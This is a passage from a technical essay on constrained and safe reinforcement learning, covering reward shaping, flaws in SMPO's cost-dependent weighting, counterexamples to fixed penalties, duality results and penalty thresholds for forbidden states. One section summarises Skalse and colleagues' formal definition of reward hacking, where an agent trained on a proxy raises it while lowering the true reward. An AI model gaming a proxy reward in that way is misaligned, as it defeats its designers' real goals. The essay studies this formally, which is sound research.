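F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

However the designer chooses Φ, the best policy for the new reward is also the best policy for the old one. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps:

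[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. If the task continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends in a final state, the designer sets Φ to 0 there. Either way, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal too.

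The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse, which is that any other change, apart from a positive linear transformation of the reward, may make the agent choose a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. SMPO's change is not a safe one, because its multiplier varies within an episode and can be negative. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number would be harmless.

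### Whether SMPO pays for circling

Safety Gym's progress reward already has the form that Ng and colleagues recommend, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal and no discount. A robot that moves away from the goal and comes back earns nothing overall. SMPO can upset this balance by giving the two legs different weights. Suppose the robot advances by 0.01 where the weight is 1 and retreats by 0.01 where the weight is 0.67, its value at x = 24. If both weights stay fixed, each loop pays

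1 × 0.01 − 0.67 × 0.01 ≈ +0.0033

A robot that did nothing else could complete 500 of these two-step loops in an episode and earn about 1.7. Steady progress at the same speed would earn 10, so a robot would favor the loops only if it had no good way forward, perhaps because hazards surrounded it.

The weights can't stay fixed if the critic is consistent, which means that its forecast at each step equals the cost of that step plus the discounted forecast at the next. When the agent takes a step, its past cost rises by c_t and its forecast changes from Q_t to Q_{t+1}. For a consistent critic, c_t = Q_t − γQ_{t+1}, and the change in x is

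c_t + Q_{t+1} − Q_t = (1 − γ)Q_{t+1}

This can't be negative, so x never falls, or never falls on average if the agent's moves or their results are random. The same is true of the regularised forecast. Once the weight has dropped to 0.67 for the retreat, it can't return to 1 for the next advance.

The gains from all the loops in an episode therefore add up to at most 0.01 times the total fall in the weight. Within the budget, the weight can fall only from 1 to 0, so the total gain is at most 0.01. The robot can keep gaining from the loop only if the critic is inconsistent, as it may be early in training, or if the robot goes over budget. Over budget, the weight can fall without limit, and the robot can again gain by retreating.

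### What a safety penalty should change

A safety penalty should fail Ng and colleagues' test, because a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged is useless when that policy is unsafe. The penalty should move policies that exceed the budget below those that don't, without changing the order of policies within the budget.

Even with positive rewards and perfect forecasts, SMPO can prefer the wrong policy when both are within the budget. Suppose one policy has a return of 14 and a total cost of 24, and another has a return of 10 and a total cost of 20. Both are within the budget, so the constrained problem prefers the first. If x stays at 24 and 20 throughout, the weighted returns are about 9.3 and 10.0, so SMPO prefers the second. In effect, SMPO imposes a somewhat lower budget than the designer set, which many engineers would accept as a safety margin.

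The sign error is harder to accept, because a robot that parks in a hazard and then drives away can score higher than one that does its job safely. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) studies shaping where the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. Reward and cost can form such a list, and if they stay separate, a designer can add potential-based shaping to the reward without affecting the cost. SMPO multiplies them together, so even otherwise harmless shaping rewards can change how the agent treats risk.

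### Repairs

The table shows the reward a robot would receive per step at x = 26 under SMPO and under each of four possible repairs. Nobody appears to have tested these repairs on SMPO. The sizes of the shift and the penalty are arbitrary.

| Scheme | Advance (reward 0.01) | Stand still (reward 0) | Retreat (reward −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPO's weight | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Add 0.02 to every reward, then apply the weight | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
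| Apply the weight only to positive rewards | −0.02 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Don't let the weight fall below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract a penalty of 0.03 instead | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Shifting all rewards until they are positive stops the robot from earning positive reward after it exceeds its cost budget, and it penalizes standing in a hazard. An over-budget robot still does better by retreating than by advancing, because the negative weight reverses the order of the rewards. The size of the shift also determines how heavily the formula penalizes cost, a choice SMPO was supposed to spare the designer. Adding 0.2 instead of 0.02 would raise the penalty for standing still at x = 26 from 0.04 to 0.4.

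The shift has to be large enough to make the worst possible reward non-negative. *engine.py* gives −10 when the physics simulation fails, and SMPO would turn that into +20 at x = 26. Adding 10 to every reward would prevent that, but it would also add 10,000 to the return of an episode in which a good agent earns about 25.

Shifting is safest when every episode has the same length, as in Safety Gym. If the agent can end an episode, the shift changes the value of doing so. For example, the delivery robot's trip ends at the door. Adding 1 to every reward, with cost left out, raises the detour's return from 6.30 to 14.33 and the shortcut's from 8.15 to 12.67, so the slower route now looks better only because it lasts longer. A robot that never delivers the parcel collects 1 per step indefinitely, for a return of 20, which is higher than either route's. Any shift above about 0.53 makes wandering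 around the yard better than taking the detour.

Applying the weight only to positive rewards avoids this. A retreat then earns a reward of −0.01 at any value of x, and the robot can't gain reward by looping, because the weight on the advance is never more than 1. Zero rewards remain a problem, though. Once the robot has exceeded its cost budget, advancing and retreating both earn negative rewards, so its best option is to stand still and earn zero. If it is in a hazard, it stays there and the violations continue.

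Bounding the weight solves the problem of scale. A lower bound of −2 would replace the −3.5 billion at x = 45 with −2. But every x from 26 upwards would then have the same weight, so an agent one violation over the limit would lose nothing more by going 50 over. The sign error would also remain. A robot that retreated by 0.01 a step for 900 steps at a weight of −2 would earn 18, which is not far below what a good agent earns by doing the task.

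A lower bound of 0 removes that gain. The agent gets no reward after it exceeds its budget, as under early termination, so it has little reason to be careful near the end of an episode. A designer who uses this bound should also leave negative rewards unweighted. Otherwise, in a task with a penalty for every step, the penalties would disappear once the agent had used up its budget.

Subtracting a penalty works for rewards of any sign and preserves the ranking of advancing, standing still and retreating. But if the penalty applies at every step on which x is over budget, the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode. A robot might do that by finishing its delivery quickly or driving into a wall.

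The designer can avoid this by applying a penalty of λ once for each unit of cost beyond the budget d, when the agent incurs it. Like the shaping rewards, these penalties telescope, so without discounting, an episode with total cost C has a total penalty of λ × max(0, C − d), however long it lasts and whatever route the agent takes. The agent still needs to know how much budget it has left, and it has to rely on its ordinary value estimates to predict an overrun. The designer also has to choose λ again.

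## Proofs that a fixed penalty can miss the policy a constraint asks for

For some problems, no value of λ makes a fixed penalty produce the policy the constraint requires, however many trial runs a designer does.

### Left or right

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 post by Csaba Szepesvári, shows this with two states, L (left) and R (right). An agent in L can stay there or move to R, and an agent in R can only stay. Each action earns a task reward r₀ and a safety score r₁. The average safety score must be at least 0, so r₁ works like a cost with its sign reversed.

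| Move | Task reward r₀ | Safety score r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Start in L, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Start in L, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Start in R, stay | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The post leaves the chance of starting in L open; let it be 0.75. If the agent moves right from L with probability q, then

average r₀ = 0.25 + 0.75q

average r₁ = 0.25 − 0.75q

The safety score stays at or above 0 as long as q is at most 1/3. Since r₀ rises with q, the best permitted policy moves right one time in three and earns 0.5.

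Suppose the designer drops the constraint and trains the agent on the single reward r₀ + λr₁. From L, staying earns 0 and moving right earns 1 − λ.

| λ | Best q | Average r₀ | Average r₁ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | any | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.525 |

Tuning λ more carefully doesn't help. At λ = 0.999, the agent always moves right and violates the safety limit by 0.5. At λ = 1.001, it never moves and earns half of what the constraint would have allowed. At exactly 1, every policy has the same score, so nothing in the score leads a learning algorithm to settle on moving right one time in three.

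Other formulas for the combined reward fail in the same way. If each action in each state earns a fixed number, the average score is a straight line in q, which is highest at one end unless it is flat. A cost-dependent weight also fails if it depends only on the current state and action. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, so a fixed reward can't make a random policy the only best one.

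In the constrained problem, the best policy can also depend on how often each starting state occurs, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be best for every mix of starting states. If the chance of starting in L falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the best q doubles to 2/3, although nothing about L has changed. The constraint applies to the average over all starts, so more frequent starts in R leave more slack for starts in L.

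How much a fixed penalty loses depends on the task. Szepesvári cites a result of Altman's that, with a single constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. In a long task, two policies that differ in one state may behave almost identically, so the safer one gives up very little reward. In the two-state example, and at the fork where the delivery robot picks its route, the choice made in that one state determines the whole outcome.

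A designer may not want a random policy anyway. Szepesvári grants that randomness is hard to defend where people expect decisions they can reproduce and explain. But ruling out random policies can greatly reduce the reward, and it makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

### A cosine and a sine

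Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, which they revised in May 2026, make the case against fixed penalties for deep learning in general. There the designer usually chooses one set of network parameters, with no randomising between alternatives. Their counterexample has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

Take ε = 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x the constraint permits, which is π/6, or about 0.52. There cos x is 0.866. With a fixed penalty the problem becomes

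minimise cos x + c · sin x

For any c below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, the answer is x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, its worst value. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives π/6.

The optimal multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²) or 0.577, fails more badly here than in the two-state example. With c = 0.577, the penalised objective is 1 at x = 0, 1.155 at x = π/6 and 0.577 at x = π/2. The right answer, x = π/6, is therefore the worst point on the whole interval, whereas in the two-state example it tied for best.

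This happens because the penalised objective is concave. It bulges upward, so its lowest points are at the ends. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in a convex problem, where the objective and the constraint curve the other way, the constrained solution minimises the penalised objective with the right coefficient. But training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

They also test the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps an adaptive multiplier and adds a squared penalty on the violation. In this example, a large enough coefficient on the squared term turns the peak at π/6 into a dip. The method found the constrained solution for each of eight values of ε from 0.1 to 0.8.

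### The case for constraints, and its limits

This mismatch between the two problems is one of the paper's three arguments; another is that penalty coefficients take effort to tune. Changing the coefficient changes the problem being solved, unlike changing a learning rate, which affects how well the algorithm solves it. In one test, the aim was to train a network that used at most half of its connections. Starting from one coefficient that kept 25% and another that kept 85%, the search took five more training runs to find an acceptable value, while a constrained method needed one run. The adaptive multiplier's step size also has to be chosen, but in a small classification task, a much wider range of step sizes than of penalty coefficients gave good results. Adapting the multiplier added about 5% to the running time in one test and under 2% in another. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that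 these are small illustrations, but the results are consistent with the spread of multipliers in the robot experiments described earlier.

The remaining argument is about what a requirement means. Under a penalty, training can favour a policy that violates the limit if its task performance is high enough, so somebody has to check the limit afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues worry that people will then relax the limit for a modest gain. This is a judgement about organisations, and they offer no experiment to support it. A designer who measures the finished policy's cost and rejects any policy over the limit still enforces it, but only after training, so each rejection wastes a run.

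Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements. They consider a penalty more natural when the aim is to discourage cost and there is no meaningful threshold. They concede that fixed penalties are easy to use and often good enough, and that constrained methods can be harder to run. Meeting a constraint on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, although a penalty has the same weakness.

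A footnote exempts penalties that apply only to violations, since a large enough penalty of this kind gives the right answer in both counterexamples. In the cosine problem, if the penalty is c times the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise, any c above 1.73 makes π/6 the unique solution. In the two-state problem, if the penalty is c times the amount by which the average safety score falls below 0, any c above 1 makes q = 1/3 the unique best policy.

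The penalty in the two-state problem depends on the policy's average performance over many episodes, so the designer can't assign it as a reward for a single move. Penalizing each episode for its own shortfall instead adds a fixed penalty to every move right from L, and the best policy is again either to always move right from L or never to do so.

### Zero duality gap

A theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict these counterexamples. It concerns how well the best multiplier can do. For a given λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian, which is the return minus λ times the difference between the cost and its limit. For a policy within the limit, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so D(λ) is never below the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the λ that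 minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the constrained optimum.

The last column of the earlier table gives D(λ) for the two-state example. D(λ) is 0.55 at λ = 0.9 and 0.525 at λ = 1.1, and it reaches its minimum, 0.5, at λ = 1. The constrained optimum is also 0.5, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this always happens in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. (A budget of zero fails this condition when costs can't be negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the budget.) The proof looks at how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any two policies, some random policy has visit frequencies exactly halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are also halfway between. The curve of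 best achievable return against budget therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and such dips are where a fixed penalty could miss the best return.

The cosine problem does have a duality gap, because its dual value is 0.5 while the best permitted x gives 0.866. Tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 would close the gap, since the sine and cosine would both average 0.5. The theorem depends on this freedom to randomise, which a designer lacks if they need one network that meets the limit every time.

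The theorem holds approximately when policies are neural networks, as they are in practice. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues point out that commonly used networks often don't meet this assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that goes left one time in three and right otherwise.

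The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about those probabilities makes the duality gap nonzero, and removing the uncertainty returns the gap to zero.

Even where the gap is zero, the theorem guarantees only that the best multiplier gives the right value, 0.5 in the two-state example, and doesn't determine which policy comes with it. The convergence result in the 2019 paper likewise bounds the distance between the dual value and the optimum. The same four researchers drew this distinction two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), which proves that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian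 at the best multiplier. If only one policy maximises it, that policy is the solution and a fixed penalty is enough, but if several do, some of them may break the constraint. In the two-state example, all policies maximise it.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy wins equally often, but a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent adjusts. The multiplier is like the opponent, so the policy to look for is one that would still do well if the multiplier were adjusted in response.

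### Mixing policies as the multiplier swings

Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier instead of fixing it, and in the two-state example this makes the policy cycle, as it did for the delivery robot. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting λ of 0.96, the agent always moves right in the first round, then never moves in the next two, when λ is 1.06 and then 1.01.

Over a cycle, its average return is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and its average safety score is (−0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0. These averages match the constrained optimum, although none of the three rounds uses the optimal policy.

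The designer can recover the correct policy by saving all three policies and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The agent then moves right from L a third of the time. In longer tasks, the agent has to keep the drawn policy for the whole episode, because switching policies midway can lead to different states. Alternatively, the designer can average how often the saved policies take each action in each state, and compute a single stochastic policy from those averages.

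This is awkward with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the policies themselves have to be averaged, and averaging the networks' parameters doesn't do that. Storing every network from a long training run is impractical. The mixture also meets the limit only on average, and Szepesvári doubts that many users would be happy with it.

Most Lagrangian methods, including RCPO, change the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. Szepesvári proposes the reverse. In his simulation of a one-state problem with two actions, the usual speeds made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely, but the policy converged when he reversed them. A fast multiplier drops towards zero when the policy meets the constraint and climbs steeply when the policy violates it. It therefore approximates a penalty on the average violation alone, under which the right policy is optimal. He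 hadn't seen a complete analysis of the method, and the slow, wavering convergence worried him even in such a simple problem.

### A reward that keeps changing

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the idea of averaging to any goal that is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Such goals include CMDPs, imitating an expert, and visiting all parts of an environment evenly. Despite the title, the paper's first lemma shows that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. Visiting all parts of an environment evenly is an example, because every fixed reward has a deterministic best policy, and a deterministic policy may be unable to cover the environment evenly.

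Zahavy and colleagues solve this with a game between two algorithms. In each round, one sets the reward based on the agent's past behaviour, and the other trains the agent on that reward. The agent's visit frequencies, averaged over the rounds, converge to a solution. This result assumes finitely many states and actions, and it requires each algorithm to do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A standard learning algorithm can train the agent, but the output is still an average of many policies.

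### Multipliers in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing old policies by adding the multiplier λ to what the agent observes. They train one policy on many values of λ, so that it learns the best response to each. After training, the agent keeps updating λ as it acts, and its behaviour changes with λ.

Their example is a patrol with three states: a base and two regions. From the base the agent must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves this exactly. With fixed multipliers on the two regions, the agent either shuttles between the base and one region, which leaves it at the base half the time, or stays in the region with the higher multiplier, unless both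 multipliers equal 1, in which case every policy ties. With λ in the state, each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its required time in that region, and rises until the agent goes there.

The accompanying theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that the rewards are bounded, and that each round of experience gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider the last assumption the most likely to fail in practice, and they prove a more technical version without it. The theorem guarantees that the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1. It also guarantees that the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the multiplier λ and B bounds how far a single reward can be from its target. In the patrol example, η is 0.5 and B is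 2/3, so the shortfall is at most 0.11 against an optimum of 0.33. A smaller η tightens the bound but makes λ adjust more slowly.

An ordinary Lagrangian method can satisfy the same averages if training never stops, but it has to relearn its policy at every switch. On the patrol task, relearning took about 8,000 rounds after λ crossed 1, whereas the policy with λ in its state switched at once. In a larger test, the agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and all 100 runs met all four targets. That test had no task reward, so it did not measure how much reward the method can earn while meeting constraints.

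The guarantee concerns averages over an unlimited run, so the agent can neglect a region for long stretches and make up for it later. This may be acceptable for a patrol, but not for a constraint on collisions.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running tally of the constraint to the state instead of using a fixed penalty. Sauté RL also adds a tally, but its ideal penalty for an overrun is infinite. In the newer method, each penalty is the change in a potential, which is a function of the tally, and so stays bounded. These penalties telescope, as in reward shaping, but they can still change which policy is best because different policies end with different tallies.

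### Goals that no reward expresses

The counterexamples are relevant to Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting when a problem includes constraints on averages, but he still advises researchers to work on single-reward methods because constrained methods use them as a component.

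Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirm nor refute it. They work out exactly what a goal must be like for it to hold. They take a goal to be a ranking of probability distributions over histories, a history being a finite record of what the agent observed and did. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

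- Completeness: the ranking compares any two distributions, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which ranks higher.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ranks equal to B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures only scales the difference between them by that step's discount.

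A limit on an average breaks independence, as the two-state example shows. "Stay" has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0, while "move" has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. An owner who insists on an average safety score of at least 0 ranks staying above moving. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with a start in R, which has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. The mixture with staying has an average reward of 0.5 and an average safety score of 0.5, and the mixture with moving has averages of 1 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owner now prefers the one with moving because its reward is higher.

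The owner's ranking also violates continuity, because no mixture of "move" and a start in R is exactly as good as staying. Every such mixture has an average reward of 1. If the start in R makes up at least half of the mixture, the safety score is acceptable and the owner prefers the mixture to staying. If it makes up less than half, the owner prefers staying.

A reward that depends on the entire history can't express this goal either, because independence and continuity don't involve memory. If the limit instead applies to each episode, and every episode over budget counts as a fixed, finite loss, the ranking satisfies the first four axioms. It fails only the fifth, because an early violation changes which later actions are acceptable. Showing the agent its running total cost fixes this.

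A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the constraint is at fault. The owner who reverses the ranking lets an agent behave worse after a start in L because other episodes happened to start in R, and few people would deliberately design a safety rule that way. The objection is fair when each violation is a separate harm, such as an injury. It is weaker for emissions or wear, where the total matters and limiting the average is a sensible way to control it.

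### When one reward can stand in for another

A designer who decides to penalize cost still has to choose the right size of penalty. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an agent trains on a proxy instead of the true reward. They call the pair hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

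Their main theorem is that, over all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same score. They assume a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current transition. The theorem also holds for any smaller set of policies that contains an open set, which means some policy together with all small variations on it. A policy's score is a linear function of its visit frequencies, and an open set allows small changes in every available direction. Unless the two scores increase in exactly the same directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. This argument doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, for which unhackable pairs of different rewards do exist.

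In the two-state example, the rewards with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.9 are an unhackable pair, since both rank policies by how often they move right. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the reward is trivial, meaning that every policy scores the same and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

The theorem compares one reward with another, so it doesn't cover replacing a limit on average cost with a penalty, because no reward expresses such a limit. It does apply when the designer sets the wrong penalty. Suppose the true penalty for a step in the delivery robot's hazard zone is 0.6 and the designer sets 0.8. Under the true penalty, the shortcut is worth 6.52 and the detour 6.30. Under the designer's penalty, the shortcut is worth 5.98, so the robot takes the detour. The pair of rewards is hackable, but the robot loses 0.22, or about 3% of the best available return. The theorem shows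 that such reversals exist, but not how large they are.

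## When a penalty is enough: forbidden states and visible budgets

In every counterexample to fixed penalties, the limit permits some cost and the best policy incurs exactly the permitted amount. Many safety rules permit no cost at all, such as the rule that a delivery robot must never run people over. When a rule forbids an outcome, a large enough penalty in the reward can replace the constraint. A penalty can also enforce a budget in every episode if the agent can observe how much of the budget remains.

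### The size of the penalty

Suppose a risky action earns g more than the safe alternative and causes harm with probability p. If the designer subtracts N when the harm occurs, the risky action gains g and loses pN on average, so the agent avoids it only if

N > g/p

For a gain of 0.2, N must exceed 2 if the chance of harm is 1 in 10, and 20 if it is 1 in 100. Rarer harms need larger penalties because the agent incurs them less often. Delayed harms also need larger penalties. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100, the harm comes 100 steps after the action and γ = 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its full size when the agent chooses, so N must exceed about 55. With a delay of 500 steps, N must exceed about 3,000.

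A designer who knows neither g nor p can set N at a million if the agent can do its task without any risk. Suppose instead that the delivery robot hits a pedestrian on 1% of trips by the shortcut and 0.1% of trips by the detour, and is perfectly safe only in the depot. If the penalty isn't discounted, the shortcut is worth 8.15 − 0.01N, the detour 6.30 − 0.001N, and staying in the depot 0.

| Penalty N | Best choice |
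|---|---|
| Below about 205 | Shortcut |
| About 205 to 6,300 | Detour |
| Above about 6,300 | Stay in the depot |

With N at a million, the robot would stay in the depot even if the detour's risk fell to 1 in 100,000, because the expected penalty would still be 10. A designer who wants parcels delivered has to choose N from the middle range, which means deciding how much risk a delivery justifies.

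Some designers charge the penalty repeatedly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. The setting has no randomness, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps whatever the agent does next. At best, then, the agent collects the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the penalties begin. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects the lowest reward, r_min, forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

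C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. Such small values are enough because the agent incurs C at every later step, for a discounted total of 100C.

### Safe value functions

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out when a penalty for failure gives exactly the same policy as a ban on failure. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their analysis uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For example, a robot that has just driven off a shelf is already outside the kernel, because it can no longer avoid hitting the floor.

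Their main theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed time, T_f. Under this assumption, once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel avoids failure and earns the highest return possible without failing. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. The robot in the depot had no such policy available, since every delivery carried some risk.

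The theorem doesn't conflict with the counterexamples. A ban on failure only removes the actions that lead out of the kernel, which leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic best policy. Once Massiani and colleagues allow a small positive risk, the problem in the counterexamples returns, and all policies tie at the only penalty that could work.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains 1 per unit of time while falling, and receives the penalty when it lands. With their settings for the shelf and the discounting, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five. The threshold grows exponentially with the length of the fall because the penalty is discounted until the robot lands. They therefore recommend penalizing the earliest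 event that makes failure inevitable. In the five-unit case, a penalty of about 2 would be enough if the robot received it when crossing the edge.

The task reward also affects the threshold. In a second example, a satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right height, at any speed, the penalty must be at least 111, because the satellite can earn reward even after failure has become unavoidable. If the reward decreases with speed and thrust, the penalty must be at least 136, because staying in some safe states earns low reward.

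The formula for the threshold needs T_f and the lowest value of any state inside the kernel, which engineers rarely know. The theorem also assumes exact values for every state. When a neural network estimates the values, a large penalty outside the kernel can distort the estimates inside it, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is then enough. They expect the method to extend to random disturbances if the agent can stay safe under any disturbance. If it can't, they expect penalties to make the agent worse at its task, and they suggest a limit on risk instead.

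### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a sufficient penalty in environments where even the most careful policy may end in harm. It calls a policy safe if, from every state, the policy reaches an unsafe state with the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. Where that probability can be zero, a safe policy never reaches an unsafe state. The paper argues for using reward alone partly because a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and a better reward needs no new learning algorithm.

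In their setting there is no discounting, and every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, D, is the longest time, on average, that an episode can take to end, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish.
- The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, take the state where their chances differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

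If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards for a step, the Minmax penalty is

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C}

and the theorem says that any lower reward for entering an unsafe state makes every optimal policy safe.

This is g/p in the worst case, where g is (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D, the most task reward that an agent could gain by switching policies, and p is C, the smallest extra risk that it could take in return. If rewards run from −1 to 0, episodes last up to 20 steps on average and C is 0.01, the penalty is 2,000.

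The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy is not safe, and compare it with one that is. From some state, the optimal policy's chance of harm is higher by at least C. The extra harm then lowers its expected return by more than (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. But neither policy's episodes last longer than D steps on average, so the optimal policy can't collect enough extra task reward to make up the difference. Its expected return would be lower than the safe policy's, so it can't be optimal.

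The argument needs two adjustments. First, if an environment has two equally safe routes, the printed definition makes C zero and the penalty infinite. C can instead be the smallest nonzero difference in risk, because the proof only uses pairs of policies with different risks. Second, the last step of the proof requires R_MIN ≤ 0 ≤ R_MAX. Suppose every step earns −1, the goal is five steps away and an unsafe exit is one step away. The formula gives a threshold of −1, but with an unsafe reward of −1.1, the agent takes the unsafe exit and loses 1.1 instead of 5. Counting 0 as the highest reward gives the correct threshold, −5.

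Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any reward above the threshold makes the optimal policy unsafe. A one-step choice between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state worth 0 is a counterexample. The threshold is −1, but the agent still chooses the goal when the unsafe reward is −0.5, or even the original 0. The Minmax penalty is therefore large enough but not always the smallest that works. This matters because large penalties slow learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a lava square, the agent took longer to settle on a policy with the larger ones.

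### Estimating the penalty during training

A designer would have to evaluate every policy from every state to calculate C and D exactly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses the state values the agent is already learning. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated, V_MIN and V_MAX, both starting at 0. When it enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with V_MIN − V_MAX, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower.

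Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues base their method on the same idea in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. They set the penalty for an unsafe transition to the gap between the highest and lowest estimated state values. According to the abstract, the method works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The abstract supports these claims with experiments and doesn't mention a formal guarantee.

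The 2023 theorem doesn't apply to the estimate. V_MIN and V_MAX replace D × R_MIN and D × R_MAX, but they come from the policies the agent has tried and from a network that can be wrong. The shortcut also sets C to 1, which is correct only when the environment has no randomness. Suppose the estimated values run from 0 to 10, and a risky route earns 0.2 more than a safe one but adds a 1% chance of a crash. The penalty has to exceed 20 to deter the agent, but the estimate is 10, so the agent takes the risky route. Its occasional crashes lower the value of the state before that route by only about 0.1, so V_MIN stays at 0 and the penalty stays at 10.

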